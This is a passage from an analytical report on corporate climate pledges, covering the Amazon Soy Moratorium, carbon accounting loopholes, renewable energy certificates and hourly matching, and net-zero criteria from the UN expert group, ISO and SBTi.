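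According to Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, nearly a third of soy expansion in the Amazon directly replaced forest when the pact began. That share then fell almost to zero, while the area planted with soy more than tripled. The Brazilian group Imaflora calculated that deforestation in the municipalities the pact monitored fell by 69% between 2009 and 2022, but this before-and-after figure includes the effects of everything else that slowed deforestation in those years. Rausch and colleagues rely on an earlier estimate that compares actual deforestation with what would probably have happened without the pact. By that estimate, the moratorium reduced deforestation in areas at risk from soy by 35% over its first ten years, saving 1.8 million hectares.

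The difference between the two figures could have other causes. The Brazilian government improved its own forest protection in the same period, and Rausch and colleagues describe the moratorium as a complement to that effort. The promise was also easy to keep because farmers could expand onto land that had already been cleared. Between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of suitable land had lost its forest before 2008, and much of it was pasture. A similar ban in a region with no spare land might have met much more resistance or had less effect.

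Some clearing may also have moved elsewhere, for example to the Cerrado, the savanna south and east of the Amazon. Rausch and colleagues accept this but call the moratorium the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy ever adopted. They are not neutral, since the team includes researchers from WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, both of which registered as outside parties in a court case over the moratorium, and WWF's Swiss branch funded some of the research. Still, the 35% estimate appeared in a scientific journal several years before the court case, and it is much lower than the 69% that the moratorium's supporters could have quoted.

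Rausch and colleagues argue that the uniform rules were crucial. Every major trader used the same cutoff date and monitoring, so a farmer who cleared forest could not easily sell the soy to a less careful buyer. The rule applied to the whole farm, so farmers could not sell soy from old fields to one customer and soy from new fields to another. The exclusion was also permanent for land cleared after July 2008, whereas Brazilian law sometimes lets farmers regularise illegal clearing later. This difference may explain why the pact discouraged clearing that was already illegal.

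### A forest pledge without them

In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an international association of retailers and manufacturers, pledged to help reach zero net deforestation by 2020. This was a target, with a number and a date, but it applied to the world's forests, so no single member could be said to have missed it. The word "help" left each company to decide its own share. "Net" allowed new trees to make up for lost forest, although a young plantation is a poor substitute for old rainforest. The pledge also set no common cut-off date and had no rule on which farms members had to stop buying from.

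The world did not reach zero net deforestation in 2020. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon had fallen to historic lows by 2012, but it was rising again well before the deadline. The goal failed, but these trends don't show how much forest the companies saved. Researchers could estimate the moratorium's effect because they knew which land it covered and when the ban applied. The Forum's pledge did not define a group of farms that they could compare with others.

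The date, the satellites and the ban probably mattered a great deal, but the two pledges also differed in other ways. The moratorium dealt with one crop in one region, where a few traders controlled most of the market and already faced boycotts. The Forum's members bought many products from many countries through long chains of suppliers. A small group of buyers with a simple problem can write a strict rule more easily and is also more likely to keep it. This is the selection problem again, though the moratorium evidence is better than the emissions evidence because researchers compared what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the moratorium.

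### How the moratorium ended

Soy growers had long complained that the moratorium punished them for clearing land legally. In August 2025 Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened a case against two industry associations and about 30 companies over the growers' complaint that the buyers were acting together as a boycott. According to *Soy Moratorium* (2026), by the Brazilian law firm Lefosse Advogados, CADE also ordered the companies to suspend the pact, but a federal court blocked the order a few days later. In November a Supreme Court judge froze all the cases.

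A state tax law then led the traders' association, Abiove, to leave the soy moratorium, which the competition case had not done. From 1 January 2026 Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, withdrew tax benefits from companies that took part in agreements stricter than national environmental law. The head of the state's soy growers' association told the Associated Press that, by state estimates, the benefits were worth about 4 billion reais ($743.5 million) a year. Abiove announced its departure on 5 January, and an official at the environment ministry said he considered the pact over.

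There was little evidence that growers had suffered. Rausch and colleagues found that ending the moratorium freed only about 739,000 hectares of suitable land that farmers had cleared legally after 2008, mostly on properties that do not grow soy. They also found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside the moratorium's area and in nearby areas outside it. They suspect much of the opposition came from people who profit from opening up new land.

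The Supreme Court tried to mediate, but Agência Brasil's *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode ampliar destruição da Amazônia* (2026) reports that the talks ended in June without agreement. On 12 August the court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional and that states could still deny tax benefits to companies that joined it. The Associated Press reported that Abiove said the ruling was unlikely to revive the pact. CADE dropped its case in September and closed it for good on 7 October.

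Rausch and colleagues expect its end to cause about 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over ten years, plus or minus 0.67 million. A preliminary study by the Amazon Environmental Research Institute estimated an increase of up to 30% by 2045. The same ministry official told the Associated Press that he did not know whether that estimate accounted for companies' own promises or foreign laws against importing such products. He thought deforestation could keep falling, though more slowly, if the government continued enforcing the law.

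The moratorium's precise wording may have made it easier to attack, because the state could identify the companies that had promised more than the law required. But it also gave others a rule they could adopt. Brasil 247's *Varejo europeu mantém veto à soja da Amazônia após saída da moratória* reported that in January supermarkets including Tesco, Aldi and Lidl told the traders they would still refuse soy from Amazon land cleared after July 2008, and asked each trader whether it would keep to that date. Most of the companies that left still have public promises to reduce deforestation, some of them through the Consumer Goods Forum. Rausch and colleagues doubt that separate promises can replace the shared rule, because farmers who clear forest could sell to buyers that do not ask about it.

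## How carbon accounting choices change what a target requires

The soy traders all used the same cut-off date and satellite images to decide whether to exclude a farm. A company with an emissions target makes most of the equivalent decisions itself, such as which year to measure from, which operations to include and how to count emissions from its electricity. Those decisions can make even a specific target like "cut emissions 50% by 2030" very demanding or nearly met already.

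### One company, four results

The table shows emissions for a hypothetical manufacturer whose output grows by half between its base year and a later year. Figures are in thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| | Base year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 40 | 36 |
| Scope 2, location-based | 60 | 54 |
| Scope 2, market-based | 60 | 10.8 |
| Scope 3 | 900 | 990 |

Scope 2 appears twice because the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's 2015 guidance requires companies to report it by two methods, as GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid where the company operates. The market-based method is based on the company's own energy purchases. In the later year the manufacturer holds renewable energy certificates for 80% of its electricity. The market-based method counts that share as zero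 emissions, which leaves 20% of 54, or 10.8.

The example assumes that all of scope 2 is electricity, that the company held no certificates in the base year, and that the uncovered 20% counts at the grid's average emission rate. It also assumes that the company neither bought nor sold any businesses and estimated scope 3 the same way in both years.

| What the target counts | Base year | Later year | Change |
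|---|---|---|---|
| Scopes 1 and 2, market-based | 100 | 46.8 | −53% |
| Scopes 1 and 2, location-based | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Scopes 1 and 2, location-based, per unit of output | 1.00 | 0.60 | −40% |
| All three scopes, location-based | 1,000 | 1,080 | +8% |

All the figures in the table are correct. If the company had promised to halve its emissions without saying which ones, it could announce success based on the first line, even though the fourth line shows its emissions rising.

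The company may also have had no part in much of the 10% cut, because six of the ten points come from scope 2. If it used 20% more electricity from a grid that emitted 25% less per unit than before, its location-based scope 2 emissions would fall to 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 of their old level, which matches the drop from 60 to 54. The cleaner grid would then account for all six points, and the company would be responsible only for the four from scope 1.

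### Base year and boundary

Suppose the manufacturer's scope 1 and 2 emissions had been 120 three years before its base year. Measured from that earlier year, emissions of 90 are a 25% cut, even though the company has saved no extra tonnes. SBTi's June 2026 standard requires companies to use the most recent year with comprehensive data as their base year. According to SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026), they may still advertise a target against an earlier year if a validator confirms that the two versions are equivalent. With that confirmation, the manufacturer could advertise a limit of 60 as a 50% cut from 120 instead of a 40% cut from 100.

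A recent base year gives a company no credit for earlier emissions cuts. SBTi considered a formula that would have adjusted each company's target for its past emissions. SBTi's *Basis for Conclusions Report* (2026) records that many companies found the formula too complex and lacked the historical data for it, and SBTi dropped it.

The organisational boundary determines which factories and subsidiaries count as part of the company. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's corporate standard lets companies count operations by the share they own or by whether they control them. If the manufacturer owns half of a joint venture that emits 30, and its partner runs the site, the first approach adds 15 to the manufacturer's scope 1 and 2 total and the second adds nothing. Under the second approach, the venture's emissions should appear in scope 3 as an investment, but a target limited to scopes 1 and 2 would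 not cover them.

Selling a dirty asset can have the same effect. Say the manufacturer sells a plant that emitted 15 in both years. Its later total drops from 90 to 75, and it can report a 25% cut while the buyer runs the plant as before. Recalculating the base year without the plant lowers it from 100 to 85 and shrinks the cut to 12%. But the company will recalculate only if it treats the sale as significant enough, and SBTi's new standard tightens the criteria for when to do so. The same problem arises if the company hands its delivery fleet to a contractor, because the fleet's emissions move from scope 1 to scope 3 even though the vehicles burn the same amount of fuel.

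### Scope 3 and intensity

Scope 3 makes up 90% of the manufacturer's base-year emissions. Scope 3 emissions grew by 90 units, equal to the company's remaining scope 1 and 2 emissions combined, so eliminating those would only have cancelled the growth.

Companies usually estimate their scope 3 emissions instead of measuring them. One common approach multiplies what a company spends by an average emissions figure for that kind of purchase. The NewClimate Institute, a research group that assesses corporate climate plans, points out that this method cannot capture a switch to a cleaner supplier. Suppose a manufacturer spends $100 million on steel and the average is 2 kg per dollar, so it reports 200 thousand tonnes. It then buys the same amount of steel from a supplier with half the emissions, at a price 20% higher. If the first estimate was accurate, its real emissions from steel fall to 100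 thousand tonnes, but its reported emissions rise to 240 thousand. A scope 3 target based on such estimates rewards a company for buying less or paying less, and penalises it for paying more for cleaner materials, which the target is meant to encourage.

A company that sets an intensity target also has to choose the unit to divide by. The manufacturer's scope 1 and 2 emissions fell by 40% per unit of output. If its prices also rose by 20%, its revenue grew by 80% and its emissions per dollar of revenue fell by 50%, with the extra ten percentage points due to the price increase.

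SBTi used to accept scope 3 targets that cut emissions intensity by 7% a year, or 30% over five years. A fast-growing company could meet such a target while emitting more. The new standard removes this option on the ground that no science-based pathway supports it. It also removes intensity targets for scope 2 but keeps them for scope 1.

### Offsets

Carbon credits are not counted in the emissions inventory, the yearly tally of scopes 1, 2 and 3, as Terrascope's *GHG Protocol and ISO merger* notes. Offsets therefore do not change any figure in the tables. They can help a company meet its pledge if the pledge lets it subtract them from the total afterwards. Under such a pledge, the manufacturer could buy credits for 1,080 thousand tonnes and call itself carbon neutral in the year its emissions rose by 8%.

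The climate benefit of a forest credit depends on a forecast that nobody can check directly. The seller predicts how much forest would be lost without the project and receives credits for the difference between that prediction and the actual loss. If the prediction is 1,000 hectares and the actual loss is 100, the project earns credits for 900. But if only 280 hectares would have been lost without the project, it saved 180, and four-fifths of the credits represent no avoided loss. Both the seller and a buyer who wants cheap credits benefit from a forecast of high losses.

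According to Hans and Mooldijk's (2026) analysis for the NewClimate Institute, *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, SBTi's new standard still bans companies from counting offsets towards their targets. The offset loophole is therefore widest in pledges that nobody has validated. SBTi has long accepted certificates, which, unlike offsets, change the market-based inventory itself.

### What certificates did for validated targets

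A data centre in Ireland can cover its winter electricity with certificates from solar power generated in Spain in the summer and say that it runs on 100% renewable energy, according to *Yapay zeka büyüdü, karbon hesabı bozuldu* in the Turkish business newspaper Ekonomim. Thomas Day of the NewClimate Institute says in the article that nobody could call a supplier and order solar power made six months ago to use this evening.

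Buying a renewable energy certificate can help if the money leads someone to build a wind or solar farm. But a wind farm that is already running earns money from its power whether or not anyone buys its certificates. If certificates are plentiful, buying one only transfers the claim to renewable power from one owner to another.

Bjørn and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, studied 115 companies with SBTi-approved targets from 2015 to 2019, using the emissions, electricity and certificate data the companies had reported to CDP. Most of the fall in reported scope 2 emissions came from certificates, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*. The researchers put the real reduction closer to 10%, which would only just fit the Paris goal of keeping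 warming well below 2°C, according to Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops*. They also estimated that 42% of the scope 2 cuts the companies had pledged would not be real unless the accounting rules changed, as Bloomberg's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits* reported.

These estimates are based on the assumption that buying certificates is unlikely to reduce emissions. If some purchases helped build new capacity, the true shortfall is smaller. The study also covers only companies with approved targets, so it provides little evidence about others. At the time, SBTi acknowledged in Accounting Today's *Companies’ climate goals in jeopardy from flawed energy credits* that there was growing concern that companies were using low-impact purchases to lower their market-based emissions without changing anything in the real world.

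SBTi's 2026 standard partly addresses this problem. Companies used to choose between location-based and market-based emissions when they set a scope 2 target. *Understanding Scope 2 in the Updated Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (SBTi, 2026) explains that all scope 2 emissions targets now start from the location-based figure. Certificates can still count as progress, but the power must come from somewhere that could plausibly serve the company's site, and generally from a project no more than 15 years old. The manufacturer could still use certificates to meet its target, but it could claim an emissions reduction only for the fall from 60 to 54.

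Companies may instead target the share of low-carbon electricity they use. That share can rise even while their emissions rise, so SBTi does not allow this kind of target for large companies whose electricity demand grows by more than 20% a year, such as owners of expanding data centres.

### Matching electricity by the hour

Annual matching compares a year's total certificates with a year's consumption. Hourly matching makes the comparison within each hour, so a surplus at noon cannot cover a shortfall at midnight.

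Suppose the manufacturer's factories use 100 MWh every hour, or 2,400 MWh a day. It buys solar power that delivers 240 MWh in each of eight daylight hours, for a total of 1,920 MWh, or 80% of its use. If purchases had to match use hour by hour, only 100 MWh would count in each of those hours, for a total of 800 MWh, or a third of its use. Market-based scope 2 would then be 36 instead of 10.8, and the cut in scopes 1 and 2 would be 28% instead of 53%.

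PV Tech's *Hourly matching could reshape Europe's solar PPA market* reports similar gaps in a model of four European countries. A solar contract in the buyer's own country reached about 46% hourly matching, a single cross-border contract about 14%, and a domestic mix of technologies about 82%. Renewabl, which built the model, sells software for buying energy, so it stands to gain if buyers care about the difference.

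Supporters of hourly matching want it mainly for its effect on investment. Solar power at noon is becoming easy to buy, but a company that must also match its evening electricity use with clean power has a reason to pay for wind, batteries or other steady supply. Linklaters' *GHG Protocol consults on changes to Scope 2 emissions reporting* warns that certificates for night hours would be scarce, but the higher prices that result are meant to encourage this investment. In the American market for hourly certificates, evening hours already sell at higher premiums, according to Google's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*.

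SBTi's second consultation draft, in November 2025, would have required companies using at least 10 GWh a year within one grid region to match 50% of their consumption hour by hour from 2030, 75% from 2035 and 90% from 2040. The solar-only manufacturer would have missed the 50% requirement.

More than half of respondents disagreed with the proposed versions of the phase-in. The most common complaints were that the tools did not exist or cost too much. Some respondents also feared that the phase-in would harm power purchase agreements, long-term contracts in which a company promises to buy the output of a particular project, often before it is built. SBTi credits these contracts with most of the new low-carbon capacity that voluntary buyers have brought about. Members of its technical council doubted the assumptions in studies that favoured hourly matching and said there was no consensus on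 its effects.

SBTi's final standard still uses annual matching to judge progress. Large companies above the 10 GWh threshold must publish the share of their electricity use that is matched hourly, and they can earn optional recognition if that share reaches 50%, or 90% from 2035. SBTi has also promised a call for evidence.

Companies sent in three-quarters of the responses, and they would have borne the cost, so their opposition is weak evidence about what would help the climate. Academics, with 3% of the responses, were the only group that leaned towards any version of the phase-in. SBTi admits that it could not systematically assess the quality of the studies that opponents cited. Hans and Mooldijk call the omission a missed opportunity and consider the science on hourly matching clear. Their case is strongest for the companies that would comply. The unresolved dispute is over how many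 would stop buying clean power if the rule became harder, because if half the buyers left, the rest would each have to do twice as much good just to keep the grid as clean as it would otherwise be.

### The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's revision

SBTi's choice may not last, because its standard requires companies to use the latest Greenhouse Gas Protocol rules, and these are under revision too. The protocol's proposal kept both scope 2 methods, but under the market-based one it would have required large companies to match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour. The certificates would also have had to come from power that could plausibly reach the company's site. Companies could no longer have used the grid average for electricity without a certificate, as the example above does. That average includes wind and solar power whose certificates other companies have claimed, so using it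 counts the same clean power twice. The proposal would have used the average of the unclaimed power instead, or a fossil-fuel figure where nobody publishes that average.

The GHG Protocol's consultation on Scope 2 accounting ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Trellis reports in *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul* that only 22% of those who commented, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. Non-profit groups and academics split about evenly, so the result was less one-sided than the totals suggest. Nellissery and Todea (2026), in *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, describe near-universal support for one part of the package, a clause protecting existing power contracts.

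In July 2026 the protocol's standards board asked for further work on several market-based approaches instead of choosing one. A working group was due to take this up in September, and SBTi expects no final decision before 2027. Meanwhile the 2015 rules still apply, including annual matching. Offering several approaches may bring in more companies, but it would also give each company another choice of method, and outsiders would have more reason to check which one it used.

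### The case for flexible rules

Companies that oppose the stricter rules mostly argue that the looser ones have worked. *Navigating the Future of Scope 2*, by Akamai, which runs a global computing network and buys clean energy itself, reports that corporate buyers in the United States have contracted for more than 100 GW of clean energy since the 2015 guidance began. The market grew under the old rules, but this figure doesn't show that the rules caused the growth.

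Mike Nolan of Schneider Electric, which advises companies on energy purchases, argues in pv magazine's *Keeping the GHG Protocol an engine of corporate PPA growth* (2026) that a company with offices and warehouses in many regions can combine its electricity demand in one contract large enough to finance a new solar farm. If every site had to buy power from its own region, the separate contracts might all be too small. He adds that most of the companies Schneider advises lack energy specialists or software for tracking hourly data. Schneider earns money from these deals, but the point about scale still holds, and SBTi exempted contracts with new projects on the same connected grid partly for that reason.

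The complaint that the registries tracking certificates aren't ready for hourly rules is borne out by their progress so far. Google, which wants hourly rules, helped fund upgrades at five of the largest registry organisations. It reports that one has met its technical milestones and expects the others to finish in early 2027. This is a good reason to phase in an hourly rule, but a weaker reason to reject one altogether.

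Among technology companies, Ekonomim reports, Google and Microsoft want clean power matched to the time and place of use, while Meta, Amazon and Salesforce want credit for investing wherever it cuts emissions most. Suppose 1,000 MWh of solar power avoids 900 tonnes of emissions on a coal-heavy grid and 300 tonnes on a cleaner one. A company on the cleaner grid would avoid three times as much by paying for solar on the coal-heavy grid, but a strict matching rule would give it no credit. Gavin McCormick of the non-profit WattTime told Trellis that such investments could be cheaper as well as more effective. However, the 900 tonnes depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the project, so this approach has the same problem as offsets.

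The NewClimate Institute proposes that companies rely less on targets measured in tonnes of emissions. A carmaker could pledge that a given share of its sales will be electric vehicles, and a clothing company could pledge that its suppliers will replace fossil-fuelled heat with electricity. An outsider can count cars sold without knowing the company's base year, accounting boundary or use of certificates. The institute estimates that five or fewer such indicators could often cover most of a company's scope 3 emissions in industries such as cars, clothing, food and technology. It wants companies to use them alongside emissions targets, and concedes that they work poorly for companies with many lines of business. The indicators also need agreed definitions, because until someone publishes an emissions limit for "near-zero-emission steel", a company that promises to buy it can decide what qualifies.

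## Criteria for what "net zero" must mean

For years companies could decide for themselves what qualified as "net zero", as they still can with "near-zero-emission steel". Scientists had defined net zero for the whole planet, where every emission counts and nobody can buy an offset from outside. A company has to decide which emissions are its own, which gases to count, how much to cut before paying someone else to remove the rest, and how fast to do it.

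### What the phrase left open

Straub and colleagues write that, to limit warming to 1.5°C, the world must reach net zero carbon dioxide in the early 2050s and net zero for all greenhouse gases about two decades later. "Net zero by 2050" could mean either, and the difference is large for a dairy company that mostly emits methane. Straub and colleagues also count targets under nine different labels as net-zero targets, including "carbon neutral", "climate positive" and "zero emissions".

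The phrase also set no minimum cut, so a company could rely mostly on credits, as the Climate Pledge allows.

Even a firm date doesn't limit how much a company emits before then. Suppose three companies each emit 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2025 and all reach zero in 2050. The first halves its emissions by 2030 and then cuts steadily to zero, emitting 875 tonnes in total. The second cuts by the same amount every year and emits 1,250 tonnes. The third stays at 100 tonnes a year until 2045, then cuts steadily to zero over five years and emits 2,250 tonnes. Warming depends on total emissions, so the third company causes more than two and a half times as much warming as the first while keeping the same promise.

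### The UN expert group's rules

In March 2022 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a group of 17 experts to say what a credible net-zero pledge by a company, bank, city or region should contain. Higham (2022) traces the decision to growing concern about greenwashing. The group, chaired by former Canadian environment minister Catherine McKenna, heard from more than 500 organisations and presented its report, *Integrity Matters* (UN High-Level Expert Group, 2022), at that November's climate summit. Ten days later the group issued a corrected version because the first had been inconsistent about reaching net zero carbon dioxide by mid-century.

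The group added a requirement to the usual definition of net zero, that the removals balancing any remaining emissions be permanent. Most of its rules for companies each close a specific loophole. The last column of the table shows whether Net Zero Tracker checks for the same thing in its yearly scores, which are discussed below.

| Loophole | Rule of the UN High-Level Expert Group | Does Net Zero Tracker's score test it? |
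|---|---|---|
| Delaying cuts until just before the deadline | Targets at least every five years, starting in 2025 | Only that an interim target exists |
| Counting carbon dioxide alone | All greenhouse gases, with separate targets for methane and others where they matter | Yes |
| Leaving out suppliers and customers | Scopes 1, 2 and 3 | Unclear |
| Cutting emissions per unit while the total rises | Absolute targets, with intensity targets only as an addition | No |
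| Buying credits instead of cutting | No credits towards interim targets, and only permanent removals for what remains at the end | Only that the company explains how it will use credits |
| Announcing a target without a plan or a budget | A public plan covering investment and executives' pay | Only that a plan exists |
| Expanding oil, gas or coal production | No new fossil fuel supply | No |
| Lobbying against climate laws | Lobbying in line with the pledge, including through trade associations | No |
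| Publishing unchecked figures | Yearly reports that an independent party has verified | Only the yearly reports |

Companies may buy carbon credits but cannot count them toward the emissions cuts their targets require. A company that emits 100 tonnes and must reach 50 by 2030 misses its target if it cuts to 60 and buys 10 credits. If it cuts to 50, the group encourages it to buy high-quality credits for the remaining 50 as a contribution beyond its target. The company can call itself net zero only when it has met its long-term target and permanent removals balance its remaining emissions.

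The fossil fuel rule is the most demanding. It would end exploration for new oil and gas fields, the expansion of reserves, and coal power by 2030 in richer countries and by 2040 elsewhere. ExxonMobil's pledge would fail because it covers only the company's own operations, and the company would also have to stop looking for oil. The group wanted to prevent companies from passing fossil fuel assets to new owners, as the manufacturer in the earlier example did with its dirty plant.

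The group's figure for 2030 was also stricter than the usual one. In the IPCC scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, total greenhouse gas emissions fall 43% below 2019 levels by 2030. The group used a narrower set, in which the world also reaches net zero for all greenhouse gases later this century and has the lowest risk of overshoot. In those scenarios, emissions fall 50% below 2020 levels by 2030. Both figures are global, and the group wanted companies that could move faster to do so.

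The group had no power to impose any of this. Its members endorsed the general thrust of the report but did not agree on every finding, and they noted that few voluntary schemes had a clear way to remove members who broke their promises. Their final recommendation was for governments to regulate, starting with the largest corporate emitters.

### Race to Zero and ISO

Race to Zero is a campaign led by the UN's High-Level Champions for climate. Companies join through partner initiatives and are supposed to meet minimum requirements called the "starting line", which reached its third version in 2022. The UN experts built on this work but differed on the timing for gases other than carbon dioxide. Straub and colleagues quote the campaign's rule as committing members to net zero for all greenhouse gases by mid-century at the latest. The expert group asked companies to match a path on which carbon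 dioxide reaches net zero by 2050 and the other gases follow "soon after".

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published net-zero guidelines in 2022, which Trellis' *ISO's new net zero standard is here* describes as loose. ISO has since based a draft standard, ISO 14060, on them, which ISO (2026) opened in June to a 12-week consultation among its members in more than 170 countries. The main change is that a company using the standard will need independent verification. Consultants' estimates for the final version range from late 2026 to about May 2027, and the text may still change.

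According to Zevero's *ISO 14060* (2026), a guide by a firm that sells carbon accounting services, the draft does not let companies count credits towards their reduction targets. It also gives each company a cumulative emissions budget, which deals with delay more directly than interim targets do. If the three companies above each had a budget of 1,250 tonnes, one that kept emitting 100 tonnes a year until 2035 would have 250 tonnes left. If it then cut emissions steadily, it would have to reach zero by 2040, ten years before its pledged date.

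*ISO 14060* (2026), by Verco, another consultancy, adds that the draft standard requires removals to last at least 100 years to count at net zero, which would exclude most cheap forest credits. The draft also lets companies make a verified claim at each stage. The lowest, "net zero aspiration", is open to a company that has made a commitment but is still compiling its emissions inventory and transition plan. Higher claims require a finished plan and then progress. Verco sees the stages as a way to give companies recognition they would otherwise wait decades for. But a company could have its "aspiration" verified without cutting any emissions, and a customer who sees "net zero" beside an ISO number may not know that. The UN experts wanted companies to meet interim targets before claiming even to be "net zero aligned".

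### How pledges score

Net Zero Tracker draws its minimum criteria from Race to Zero, the UN experts and ISO's guidelines. Its analysts, many of them volunteers, read public documents in several languages with help from automated searches.

The share of targets that met every criterion rose from 5% in 2024 to 7% in 2025 and 11% in 2026. The 2025 share represents 90 companies. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford reports that this was double the 45 of a year earlier, which would put the 2024 share closer to 4%. Companies did fairly well on interim targets, published plans and yearly reports, which many large firms already produced. They did worse on covering all gases and explaining their use of credits. Almost a third of the companies in the database allow credits towards their net-zero targets, and 60% of those set no conditions, such as a maximum share.

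A pass rate this low makes the typical pledge look worse than it is, because a company that misses one criterion fails the whole test. If 70% of companies met any given criterion, and the seven criteria were independent, only 8% would meet all seven. A company with an excellent plan fails if it never says which gases its target covers.

The test is also easier than the rules behind it. It doesn't check whether a company is opening new oil fields, lobbying against climate laws or setting an interim target large enough to matter. The written list for 2025 has eight criteria, but the charts show results for only seven, leaving out coverage of all three scopes, so it is unclear whether a company can pass while ignoring emissions from its suppliers and customers. The 11% is probably an upper limit on the share of companies that meet the UN experts' standard. A UN progress review, *Integrity Matters*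 (2024), also found that only a small fraction of corporate targets matched the experts' criteria, and listed the failure to phase out fossil fuels among the gaps.

The Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, by the NewClimate Institute and the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, studies fewer companies in more depth. It rates how much each company discloses about its climate strategy and, separately, how credible that strategy is. The latest edition, from 2025, covers 20 of the largest companies in technology, fast fashion, food and farming, and car manufacturing. All 20 scored below the middle grade, though some individual practices were good, according to Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025). The NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* adds that none had credibly committed to changing its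 core business in line with the 1.5°C goal. Few carmakers, for instance, were moving away from combustion engines fast enough.

It is hard to say whether the Monitor's results have improved, because its four editions since 2022 have each covered a different selection of companies, 55 in all across 15 sectors. Trellis' *Steeper corporate emissions cuts needed* reports that the 2024 edition found 51 companies planning a median cut of about 30% by 2030 across their own operations and supply chains, while the researchers considered 43% the minimum. The 2025 edition treats 2030 targets differently, so its results can't be compared directly with that median.

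The Monitor and Net Zero Tracker both report that most pledges fall short, but they are not independent, because the NewClimate Institute helps produce both. The institute also campaigns for stricter standards. Others can check the grades because the institute's criteria and the companies' documents are public, but grading a pledge's credibility takes more judgement than checking whether it has an interim target.

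### Whether the criteria tightened pledges

The share of companies that passed Net Zero Tracker's test more than doubled between 2024 and 2026. This is the best evidence that the criteria worked, and other findings give it some support. Straub and colleagues cite 2024 research by the NewClimate Institute, which found a sample of firms replacing vague carbon neutrality claims with clearer plans to cut emissions. Among the 100 largest private companies, which face less scrutiny than listed ones, 44 had net-zero targets in 2025, and 59% of those had published a plan, up from 20% of the 40 with targets in 2024.

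The criteria may not have caused the improvement. Net Zero Tracker began scoring companies in 2022, the year the main criteria appeared, so it has no earlier scores to compare with. It has also become better at finding documents, especially in languages other than English. Many large companies had begun preparing for upcoming European reporting rules, and some may have published plans because a regulator would soon ask for them.

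In 2025, about 13% of companies in the Race to Zero campaign met all the criteria, compared with 4% of other companies with targets. Joining may have led members to improve their pledges, but companies with good pledges were also more likely to join. It is more telling that about 87% of members did not meet all the criteria, which are based partly on the campaign's own minimum requirements.

Straub and colleagues also examined the climate targets of the 30 largest food and farming companies in January and July 2025. Vague targets were disappearing, and the companies either dropped them or replaced them with more specific ones. The dates were moving as well:

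| Target date | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2029 | 0 | 10 |
| 2030–2034 | 6 | 10 |
| 2040–2044 | 8 | 2 |
| 2050 | 15 | 3 |

The companies lost 14 targets with deadlines before 2035 and gained 18 with deadlines in 2040 or later. Some of the early targets may never have been realistic, and the researchers suggest that dropping them could reduce greenwashing. But the UN experts had prioritized near-term cuts, and these pledges became clearer about 2050 while requiring less of current managers. Six months in one sector is too little to establish a general trend.

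The totals don't show that stricter criteria drove companies away from net zero altogether. The number of large listed companies with net-zero targets kept growing after the UN report. It was about 930 in mid-2023 and levelled off only in 2026, amid a political backlash that was strongest in the United States. That year, 92% of the governments and companies that Net Zero Tracker follows kept the same or a similar target status.

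Individual rules did deter some companies. Shell and other oil companies left an expert group advising the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) because they rejected standards that ruled out new fossil fuel exploration, and many banks have left their net-zero alliance. Companies seem to have kept using the term "net zero" while resisting the rules that would have cost them most.

### Choosing among criteria

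When Guterres set up the expert group, its terms of reference criticised the growing number of criteria and benchmarks and their uneven rigour. The number has grown since then, and in June 2026 alone, SBTi published its new corporate standard and ISO released a draft international net-zero standard and a final net-zero standard for financial institutions (Linklaters, *ISO consults on draft international net zero standard*, 2026).

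Straub and colleagues think the main frameworks are converging and will leave less room for vague promises. The frameworks do agree on some points. ISO's draft refers to SBTi's standard, and neither lets companies count carbon credits towards their emissions cuts, so a company that wants to meet its target by buying credits gains little by switching between them.

Standards differ on which removals count. The UN experts required "permanent" removals without saying how long that meant, while ISO's draft says at least 100 years. Straub and colleagues argue that carbon from fossil fuels stays in the atmosphere for thousands of years, so removals that balance it must last as long. When they examined the food companies, SBTi's guidance for farming and forestry allowed land-based removals to count towards targets, and a fast-growing number of those companies planned to use them without saying how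 much. A food company that hoped to count newly planted trees therefore had good reason to prefer SBTi's rules to stricter ones.

The UN experts also wanted a third party to verify each company's method, but they left the choice of checker open, naming five possible sources, including SBTi and ISO, "among others". If the checkers compete for companies' fees, the lenient ones may attract more business. The evidence for this is indirect, since the surveys of pledges do not record why a company chose one standard over another.

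A company can use the phrase "net zero" without meeting any standard, even a lenient one, unless a regulator or a court objects.

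## How the Science Based Targets initiative checks targets

Companies that want an outsider to vouch for their climate targets usually go to the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi). WWF, CDP and others founded it in 2015, and it is now a British charity. The charity writes the standards, and its wholly owned company, SBTi Services, checks targets against them, according to SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*. Foundations including the Bezos Earth Fund and the IKEA Foundation have funded SBTi, and companies pay SBTi Services to check their targets.

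SBTi earns money from the companies it assesses, and it could lose customers if it made its standard stricter. A separate subsidiary checks the targets, which distances the people who write the rules from individual cases, but the charity still has a reason to keep companies in the scheme. Its influence also depends on how many companies take part. *Corporate Climate Targets* (2025), by the law professor Nadav Orian Peer, reports that by late 2023 companies that had set or promised SBTi targets made up 39% of the value of the world's listed companies. In 2022 the Biden administration proposed requiring major federal contractors to set targets and have SBTi validate them.

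### From commitment to published target

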